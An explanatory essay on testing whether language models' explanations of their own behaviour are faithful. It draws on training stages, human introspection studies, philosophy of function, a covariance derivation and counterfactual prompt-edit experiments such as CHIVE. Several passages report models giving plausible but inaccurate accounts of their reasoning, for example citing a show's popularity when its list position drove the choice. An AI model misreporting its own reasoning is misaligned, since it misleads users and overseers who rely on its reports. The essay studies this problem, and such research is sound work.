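# Testing whether a language model's explanations of its own behaviour are accurate

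## What a model claims when it says why it behaves as it does

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about their own output. When someone asks a model why it behaved as it did, researchers call its answer a self-explanation. People tend to rely on self-explanations because they are easy to get and read like first-hand accounts. To test whether a self-explanation is accurate, a researcher first has to know what it claims.

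In an invented exchange, a user tells a chatbot that she is waiting for a biopsy result and cannot sleep. The chatbot's reply begins, "I completely understand, and we'll get through this together." She asks why it wrote that, and it answers, "To reassure you and build rapport."

That answer is a functional explanation, which explains a behaviour by its purpose. "Why did you write that?" covers three separate questions, and the answer would have to mean something different for each.

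| Question | Term | What "to reassure you" would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt or conversation made the sentence appear this time? | Trigger | The user's worry set it off, and a calm message would have drawn a different reply |
| What computation inside the network produced it? | Mechanism | Something in the network stood for her distress and for the calming effect of the words, and this made the words more probable |
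| What training data or reward gave the model the habit? | Origin | Training favoured such sentences because they reassured people |

The answer can be right in one row and wrong in another. Suppose the chatbot comforts worried users and nobody else. The answer is then right that worry is the trigger, but it could still be wrong about the origin. The habit could have come from sample replies by writers who were following a house style, without anyone checking whether the words reassured readers. The answer can also be right about the origin and wrong about the trigger. Raters may have rewarded comforting replies because they found them comforting, but the sentence appeared in this conversation because the company running the chatbot had put "be warm with every customer" into its hidden instructions. In that case, a user asking about parking would also have got a reply with "together" in it.

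The mechanism is a further matter again. A network could respond to worry, after training that rewarded reassurance, by continuing a stock phrase, with nothing inside it that stands for the effect on the reader. (Whether a trained habit is "for" anything at all also depends on which sense of purpose one has in mind.)

### How training could produce the sentence

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to calculate probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights in stages, and any stage could have led the model to produce the comforting sentence.

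In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text, such as books, articles and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out that predicting such text well requires some model of the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. On forums about illness, strangers often tell each other that they understand and will get through it together. A model that predicts those threads well can produce such a sentence before anyone has rewarded it for anything.

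Marks and colleagues think something like this explains chatbots' emotive language. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and they know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward expressions of emotion. People inside the company are well placed to know, but their not knowing of such a reward is weaker evidence than a search of the training data would be. The "our" in "our ancestors" also differs a little from the "we" in the invented reply, which joins the speaker to one listener rather than to the species.

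A language model that has only been pretrained just continues the text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

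Supervised fine-tuning starts that conversion. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model, still by next-token prediction, to produce similar answers. If the writers of the sample answers opened with sympathy whenever a question sounded anxious, the model will tend to do so too, but the data usually doesn't include the writers' reasons for choosing those words.

Preferences come next. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The answers and the rater's choices make up the preference data. One of Lambert's examples resembles the invented exchange. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One possible reply bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. A warmer one calls the situation stressful and the panic normal, then suggests a quick practice run and choosing the one or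 two points that matter most. Most raters would probably pick the warmer reply. But it also contains more specific advice, and the preference data doesn't show whether a rater chose it for the sympathy, the advice or both.

Raters cannot score every answer a model will ever produce, so developers use the preference data to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the raters' choices as well as it can:

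P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. If sympathetic answers tended to win, for whatever reason, sympathy now raises the score.

In reinforcement learning, the model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and each update adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model scores the whole reply, whereas fine-tuning works token by token, so a sentence can become more probable because of the sentences around it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually also add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. A phrase from the forum threads can therefore survive this stage without being rewarded, as long as it didn't lower the score.

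In production, companies repeat this cycle with new preference data and new reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists other language models' judgments among the common sources of preferences. If a model did the rating, no person may have read the sentence during training, let alone felt reassured by it.

A habit will often come from a combination of these stages. For example, a model might learn a phrase in pretraining, learn from sample answers to use it in response to anxious questions, and then use it frequently because it was rewarded for doing so.

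### What the model can draw on when someone asks

The model doesn't necessarily have access to any of this history. Each update makes small changes to an enormous number of weights, the next update changes them again, and the final weights don't record which example or rater caused which change. When the user asks her question, the network has only its weights and the text of the conversation. Any sample answers, preference data and scores that were kept stay with the developer.

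A court case shows how easily people forget this. In February 2026, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage filed a complaint against Google, and their evidence included an answer in which Gemini "confirmed" that N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* was in its training data. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) objects that Gemini had no way of knowing. That may be slightly too strong. Ball mentions that researchers increasingly question the standard account of what models retain, and a model that can recite long passages of a novel has some basis for inferring that it was trained on it. But anyone who saw the recitation could make the same inference. One of the law firms replied that the complaint did not depend on Gemini's answer, because it also showed the model reproducing passages word for word. A model's habit of comforting people is harder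 to trace to its training data than a novel is, because there is no passage to match.

The explanation "to reassure you and build rapport" probably draws mostly on human accounts of why people comfort each other. Novels, advice columns and nursing manuals are full of such accounts, and "to reassure" is the standard reason in them. A model would be likely to give that reason whatever the network had computed a moment earlier. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises the same difficulty with a test that asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its "creative process". A person would likely respond by looking inward, at what they had imagined or found difficult. It is much less clear that a model's answer counts as introspection.

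The model may also have learned from documents about itself. Developers publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave, journalists write about chatbot training, and some of this text ends up in training data. Such text can affect a model's behaviour as well as its self-description. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though the researchers had given it no examples of doing so. A model could therefore output "I was trained to be warm" and be right about the origin of its warmth, just as an outsider who had read about its training could be.

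The model can also pick out the user's worry in the transcript as the likely trigger, as any other reader could. The internal states that produced the sentence may influence the explanation too, but only measurements inside the network can determine whether they do. Of these sources, only the internal states could give the model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same transcript lacks.

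### The same problem in people

People can also be wrong about why they behave as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study they ran in a store under the guise of a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Unlike knit, sheerness or weave, position does not seem like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

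Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked what caused a judgment infer a plausible cause, using theories that come largely from their culture, rather than remembering how they made the judgment. On this account, their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by comparing people's reports about their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and then reported how each fact had affected their opinion of her. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed these effects. For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −.31, and the outsiders' guesses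 were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson drew a strict rule from this, which also works for language models: a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson concede in their article that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people can never report accurately. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that the article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing the work. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case tests the wrong thing, because introspection concerns the process of deciding and not the psychological causes behind it. In the terms used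 for the chatbot, the shoppers were wrong about the trigger, which leaves open how much they knew about the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the compatible point that people may be able to report information that figured in their thinking without having access to the process that used it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a result for language models much like the one about outsiders. It compared models' answers about themselves with how the models behaved. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did (+0.35 against +0.24), and a model's answers fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' (+0.02). Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at telling which tendencies were their own. Predicting behaviour is a different task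 from explaining one sentence after the fact, so this result does not refute the chatbot's answer, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the answer draws on private information.

### Plausible and faithful

The stocking buyers' explanations were plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an explanation as plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. For a claim like "to reassure you", the definition of faithful needs to be wider, because the training that gave the model the habit is also a cause. A faithful explanation is then one that matches the actual causes of the behaviour, whether or not it sounds convincing. "Because the sample answers opened that way" might be the faithful explanation, even though it would sound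 odd to a worried person.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives a clear example of plausibility without faithfulness. Developers add a component that explains a system's decisions, and train it on explanations written by people. The component learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing ensures that its text reflects how the system decided. A chatbot has no such separate component, but its training also favours plausible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of self-explanations partly to the range of human text in training and partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater can judge whether an explanation such as "to reassure you" sounds sensible, but normally cannot check whether it is true.

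*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it got there, while a convincing explanation can leave out what influenced the output. The paper also warns that asking for an explanation along with the task may itself change the model's behaviour. In the invented exchange, the user avoids this problem by asking afterwards, but the model is then explaining a sentence it has already written.

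In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to explain their answers on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. These results may not apply to larger models or to tasks very different from classification, such as comforting someone.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models by having them guess an author's age and then, once told the correct age, explain their errors. The explanations attributed the errors to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with 68 of 114 using some form of the word "stereotype". The study concludes that such explanations belong to "a genre of plausible text generation" and should not be taken as a record of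 how the model reached its judgment. The counts alone cannot prove that, since a model might really have relied on a stereotype. But a thoughtful person would also admit to stereotyping after such a mistake, and the wording doesn't show whether the model relied on a stereotype or only produced a plausible explanation.

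## When a trained behaviour has a purpose and when it is a side effect

Explaining that a sentence was written "to reassure you" treats one of its effects as the reason for it. But most things have several effects. A heartbeat circulates blood and makes a sound, and biologists call only circulation the heart's function. Philosophers have argued for decades about what distinguishes a function from a side effect. They mostly discussed organs and tools, but much of their work also applies to a chatbot's habits.

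### Functions and by-products

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. In a survey also titled *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credited Wright's article with reorienting the debate. He described much of the work since then as refinement of Wright's idea, including work by people who resisted that description.

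One opponent, Cummins (1975), argues in *Functional Analysis* that a function can explain why something is there only if somebody put it there. We can say that a sundial's upright pin is there because it casts a shadow, since a designer put it there believing that it would. Cummins then imagines that the "sundial" is really a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function now, but that function doesn't explain how the stone got there.

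Cummins denies that natural selection puts organs in place for what they do, as a designer would. His example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny pump that freshwater protozoa use to expel excess water. Some marine protozoa also have the pump, although they have no excess water to expel, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. A protozoan has the pump because its genetic plan specifies one, and mutations change plans regardless of what the pump does. Selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set" of plans. For Cummins, a function explains how a larger system does what it does. The pump, for example, explains how a freshwater protozoan avoids bursting.

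On this view, the comforting sentence has the function of calming people if it helps to explain how the chatbot's replies calm them. A researcher could establish that by studying readers, without knowing anything about the training. The difficulty is that the sentence also has other effects, such as making replies longer and perhaps keeping people subscribed. Cummins raised a similar problem for his opponents, noting that a heartbeat also keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. His own account addresses what the sentence does in a system that someone has chosen to explain. Someone who asks a chatbot why it has a habit usually wants to know where the habit came from, and Wright's definition is a better starting point for that question.

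Wright's definition is easy to misuse, because people are good at inventing uses for things. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused evolutionary biologists of routinely dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use for each one, when a trait's present use may have nothing to do with its origin. Their title refers to the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The architect of St Mark's in Venice wanted a dome on arches, and the spandrels were a by-product, although each one now holds a mosaic that fits so well that the space looks designed for it.

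*The Nature of Selection* (1984), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, illustrates the difference with a child's toy, a closed tube with several levels whose holes get smaller from each level to the next. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are also the green ones, reach the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. Size determines which balls fit through the holes, so painting a large ball green would not help it reach the bottom.

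Training can sort answers in the same way. A behaviour has a purpose if training selected for one of its effects, and is a side effect if training made it common only because it accompanied something else that training selected for.

### Whether training counts as selection

Evolution works on populations over generations, whereas developers usually train a single network. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) defend comparing training to evolution in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They describe a simple learner that picks responses at random and gives a response more weight each time it succeeds. If we treat the weights as shares of a population and the reward as fitness, the learner behaves like a population under natural selection. For a chatbot, the members of the population are the possible answers to a prompt, which compete for probability.

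Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training to artificial selection. They say the comparison is weakest in how changes arise, because mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. They don't think this difference matters, because either process yields a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. But the difference seems to weaken Cummins's objection. Reward changes the weights of the network that produced the answer, rather than only removing bad plans from a set, and Cummins says natural selection cannot change a genetic plan in this way.

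Part of the objection still holds, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces sometimes. If the model learned "we'll get through this together" from forum threads, a later reward can explain why it writes the phrase so often, but not how it became able to write it.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses training history to decide what a model's outputs are for. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts as success whatever outcome helped to establish a behaviour. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or at least food. A frog that catches a black speck that isn't food has therefore failed.

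Williams applies this to a model that has only been pretrained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard yet. "Warsaw" would now be a false answer to a question about the capital, but it would still be the most likely next word, and pretraining rewards only predicting the likely word. True answers became common in pretraining because true statements are often the likely ones in human text, just as the small balls happened to be green. Williams thinks training on human preferences is different because the raters judge what answers mean, so the appropriateness of the answers is "not merely a fortunate side effect" but a cause of the model's habits. That is plausible for the raters' choices, but it is less certain that their reasons survive the later steps of training, as the stages below show.

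Explanations from training can also be used to make predictions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this the "teleological approach" in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. When they tested models of the time, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. They compare such effects of training to human back pain, which partly results from a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They also cite Gould and Lewontin, and do not expect training goals to explain everything a model does. Their analysis leaves out the later training that makes a model conversational, which matters most for a habit of comforting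 people.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, are more sceptical about what training history can show. They criticise the argument that a model cannot really have beliefs, or really reason, because developers only trained it to predict the next token. They object that this fact is compatible with any output, so it cannot be used to predict which one the model will produce. The same objection applies to vague functional explanations. "It was trained to be helpful" would fit a warm reply, a brisk one or a list of phone numbers. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem because they named a measurable quantity and predicted in advance whether accuracy would rise or fall. Anyone who claims that training favoured reassurance likewise has to name the reward and say how the model would have turned out under a different one.

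### Four things people call a purpose

When the chatbot answers "to reassure you", a listener could take it to mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The purpose of a trained behaviour could mean what the developer intended. The company may have written that its assistant should comfort people in distress, and its documents or staff could confirm this. But an intention doesn't guarantee anything about the training. Cummins says that a designed object exists because its designer believed it would have some effect, whether or not it does. Similarly, a company could want warmth and still collect preference data in which warmth made no difference to which responses were preferred.

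The "purpose" of a trained behaviour could mean what the reward favoured. This is Wright and Sober's sense of the word, and the one it has here when used without a qualifier. A company can give a behaviour this kind of purpose without intending to, for example if raters turn out to like flattery and rate it highly.

The answer could also describe a goal that the model pursues in the conversation. Something in the network would then represent the user becoming calmer and guide the choice of words, so the model would try another approach if its first one upset her. Training history doesn't settle whether the model has such a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence leaves open whether language models have dispositions stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues add that explaining a behaviour by training doesn't have to rule out explaining it by goals,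 just as explaining a person's action by their neurons doesn't have to rule out explaining it by what they wanted. A phrase could therefore have become common as a side effect of training and still serve a goal now.

Finally, it could mean the effect on the user, who may feel calmer or patronised after reading the sentence. Her reaction doesn't by itself explain why the model has the habit, just as people using the fallen stone to tell the time doesn't explain why it fell.

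A behaviour's effect on users can later become its purpose. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* illustrates this with WD-40 and Play-Doh. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so the paper denies that it has become a lubricant. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Similarly, if users happen to like a model's comforting phrase, pleasing them is a side effect, like WD-40's lubrication. It becomes more like a purpose if the company collects their thumbs-up ratings and trains the next model on them, much as Play-Doh's manufacturer adapted it for play.

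### How a feature spreads without a reward of its own

A little mathematics shows how far a side effect can go. Let p0(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt before reinforcement learning, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Suppose training turns these probabilities into

p(y) = p0(y) · e^(η·r(y)) / Z

The number η (the Greek letter eta) sets how strongly training pushes towards reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy, or set of probabilities over answers, is exactly the best one when training maximises the average reward minus the usual penalty for drift, which here is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Real training only approximates this policy.

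If η increases slightly, each answer's probability changes at the rate p(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. Answers with above-average rewards gain and the others lose. Now let f(y) be 1 if the answer has some feature, such as a reassuring sentence, and 0 if it doesn't. The frequency of the feature is the sum of p(y) · f(y) over all answers, so the frequency changes at the rate

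sum of p(y) · f(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = average of f·r − (average of f) · (average of r) = Cov(f, r)

This is the covariance of the feature and the reward, calculated from the current probabilities. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to earn more reward than answers without it. The Price equation in evolutionary biology is closely related, and relates the change in a trait to its covariance with fitness. A feature will become more common if it is positively correlated with reward, even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

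Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, 30% of the model's answers to worried users are both helpful and reassuring, 20% are only helpful, 10% are only reassuring and 40% are neither. In total, 50% are helpful and 40% are reassuring. The table compares two possible rewards, each with η = 1. One gives 1 point for help and nothing for reassurance, and the other does the reverse.

| Kind of answer | At the start | After rewarding only help | After rewarding only reassurance |
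|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and reassuring | 30% | 44% | 48% |
| Only helpful | 20% | 29% | 12% |
| Only reassuring | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Neither | 40% | 22% | 24% |
| All reassuring answers | 40% | 49% | 64% |

When only help is rewarded, the share of reassuring answers rises from 40% to 49% at η = 1, even though reassurance was not rewarded. As η grows, nearly all answers become helpful, and reassurance levels off at 60% because 60% of helpful answers were reassuring at the start. When only reassurance is rewarded, its share reaches 64% at η = 1 and approaches 100% as η grows. Help is then the side effect, rising from 50% to about 60% of answers at η = 1.

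Someone who saw only that the model had become more reassuring could not tell which reward had caused the change, because a weak reward for reassurance would also produce an overall share of 49%. The shares among helpful and unhelpful answers are more informative. When only help earns reward, the reassuring share stays at 60% among helpful answers and 20% among unhelpful ones, whatever η is. When reassurance earns the reward, those shares rise to about 80% and 40%.

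The formula treats every answer as separate, but in a real network the same weights produce all of them. An update that makes helpful, reassuring answers more probable may also make the model warmer when there is nothing to help with. Reassurance could then become more common among unhelpful answers without being rewarded, so a change in the shares is only suggestive evidence.

Training could also have had the opposite side effect. If the most useful answers had tended to be curt, rewarding usefulness would have made the model less reassuring, and a user might have concluded that its makers disapproved of warmth.

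A feature can also serve a purpose and be partly a side effect. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for help and another for reassurance. Covariances add up, so we can calculate separately how much each reward contributes to the spread of reassurance. At the start, the link with help contributes 0.10 and the direct reward contributes 0.24, so about 29% of the initial growth would be a side effect. The explanation "to reassure you" would then give a real purpose of the habit but omit part of the reason it spread.

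### Adding the phrase to a fixed answer

Sober's toy suggests a better way to separate the two cases, which is to paint the ball. Take one answer, add the reassuring sentence, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the rewards:

difference = r(answer with the sentence) − r(same answer without it)

If the reward is only for help, the added sentence makes a difference of 0, because the advice is the same in both versions. If the reward is for reassurance, the difference is 1. Reassurance becomes more frequent overall in both cases, so its frequency alone doesn't show whether it was rewarded.

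Adding a sentence of sympathy might change a real reward because it makes the answer longer. A researcher can check this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead. The effect of sympathy may also vary between answers. For example, the reward might go up when sympathy comes before good advice and down when it replaces the advice. The comparison therefore needs many answers of the kinds the model produced during training.

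Even a clear difference doesn't show whether training favoured a sentence for its effect. Raters might prefer "we'll get through this together" because it comforts them, or because their instructions ask for empathy and the sentence obviously shows it. Only in the first case did training favour the sentence because it reassures. The same problem arises in deciding whether a frog's snapping is for catching flies or black specks. To separate the comfort from the wording, a researcher could replace the sentence with different words that readers find equally comforting, or find conversations in which the same words comfort nobody. If the reward stays high in the first test and drops in the second, this supports the claim that reassurance was the purpose. The opposite pattern counts against it.

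### Selection happens in stages

Training on human preferences selects features in at least three stages, although this section has so far treated the reward as a single thing. Raters choose between responses, a reward model is fitted to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is the chatbot itself. A feature can be a side effect at one stage and be rewarded directly at the next.

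Suppose raters compare answers from the same starting mix and care only about helpfulness. They always pick the more helpful answer, and choose at random if two are equally helpful. Suppose also that the reward model can detect reassuring words but cannot tell good advice from bad. In that mix, 75% of the reassuring answers are helpful, compared with 33% of the others, so a reassuring answer will beat a non-reassuring one in about 71% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.89 points, which the reward model learns to give for reassurance.

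In this example, no rater chose an answer because it was reassuring, but adding a reassuring sentence to an otherwise unchanged answer raises the reward model's score by 0.89. Reinforcement learning at η = 1 then raises reassurance from 40% to 62%. The 60% ceiling no longer applies because the policy is now rewarded for the reassurance itself.

The example is extreme, since a reward model that cannot recognise help at all would be useless. Real reward models fall somewhere between that and perfect recognition, which would leave reassurance unrewarded, and how much they reward warmth alone has to be measured. But the example shows why a report of the fixed-answer comparison should state which stage was tested. The comparison would correctly find no preference for the sentence among the raters and a strong one in the reward model.

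This limits what Williams's argument about raters can show. Raters' judgments about meaning do produce the preference data, but the policy learns from the reward model's scores, which may depend on wording that only happened to accompany the preferred answers. This can also happen when raters choose answers because they find them comforting. The reward model might learn to score answers on little more than the word "together", and reinforcement learning would then favour the word even in replies where it comforts nobody.

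In the example with raters who care only about help, the explanation "to reassure you" is false, even though the reward model gives higher scores to reassuring sentences, because nobody's comfort influenced the raters' choices. For the explanation to be true, the comfort that a reader felt, or that a rater expected a reader to feel, must have influenced those choices, and the reward model must have passed that influence on. The reader would usually be a rater looking at someone else's conversation. It would be the user with the biopsy, or someone like her, only if the company also trains on ratings from such users.

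## Experiments that change the prompt

If the user's worry triggered "we'll get through this together", the chatbot should write that sentence less often to someone who isn't worried. A researcher can check this with a counterfactual test, changing one thing, running the model again, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The researcher might keep the mention of the biopsy but replace "I cannot sleep" with "I'm curious how long these take". Anyone who can send prompts to a model can do this, without access to its weights or training data.

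Researchers need to run each version several times, because chatbots normally choose each token at random, according to probabilities the network calculates. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to identical prompts, and explain those answers differently. Suppose the comforting sentence appears in 24 of 30 replies to the worried message and 22 of 30 replies to the calm one, so worry makes little difference. A researcher who ran each version once would still have about a one in five chance of seeing the sentence only in the reply to the worried message, and might conclude that worry triggered it.

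### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against them directly. But they can test how well the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when its input changes, which is called counterfactual simulatability. If a chatbot says it comforted a user because the user seemed worried, an observer would expect it to offer less comfort in reply to a calm message. A vague explanation such as "I wanted to be helpful" wouldn't help the observer predict that change.

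The observer might have guessed correctly anyway, since most people would expect a chatbot to comfort worried users more than calm ones. A fair test therefore compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

The new input also has to be close to the original one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what the model would output about dollar bills, and a wrong guess wouldn't show that the explanation was unfaithful.

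### Planted hints

In much of the earlier research, researchers planted the causes themselves. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023). A researcher adds a hint to an exam question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", then removes it and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful explanation of the original answer should mention it, but models' explanations rarely did.

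The design gives researchers a known cause, but it covers only one feature of the prompt and one behaviour. Success with hints may therefore not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. A user who asks why a chatbot comforted her hasn't planted anything in the prompt, and the cause could be her tone, the word "biopsy", an instruction she can't see or something nobody has thought of.

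Mayne, Kang and colleagues raise another problem, which they call a vanishing signal. Newer models are less likely to follow misleading hints, and when a hint has no effect, the explanation has no influence to reveal or omit. A model could then appear more faithful just because it had become harder to mislead.

### How CHIVE finds a trigger

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find triggers that nobody planted. It works in four steps.

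CHIVE first gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9.

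The second step is screening. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results.

The investigator then edits the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and collects new responses after each edit. A separate model answers the fixed question for each response. The table lists some of the edits for randomNum.

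| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | About 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | About 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only max, to a | About 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | About 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | About 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | About 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | About 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | About 43% |

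Removing the other code barely changed the error rate, but replacing both names with neutral ones almost eliminated the error. Changing either name alone made it uncommon. The trigger therefore seems to be the combination of two names that suggest the ends of a range.

In the last step, verification, a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five such scores and kept investigations with a mean of at least 8.

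In the randomNum investigation, the investigator also considered a functional explanation, that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. The investigator rejected this because the error persisted when the prompt explicitly asked for bugs. That seems too quick, because the request halved the error rate. It could have done so by making Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, or by making it less reluctant to criticise the code. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the investigator's explanations as ground truth, and score predictions using only the measured effects of the edits.

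Another of their examples closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with stockings. A prompt listed 14 television shows and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two for a short story. With *Phineas and Ferb* first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the number fell to 4. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so the stated reason left out the most important factor, which was the show's position in the list.

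### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The gap reduces mistakes due to chance, since a rate measured from 30 responses can easily be off by about nine points.

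They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that another run didn't reproduce. Filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced the 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The main results therefore apply to behaviours with fairly clear triggers. A habit of comforting people, for example, might depend on many small cues, so claims about it might never pass the filters. However, the main findings also held on the full set.

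In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It scored 0.814, the chance that it would give a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues then let it use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

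- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a score of 0.810.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, gave 0.808.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, gave 0.812.

None of the tools helped Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's outputs in 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, and found the connection stated explicitly in only 3. They did not test tools that alter activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

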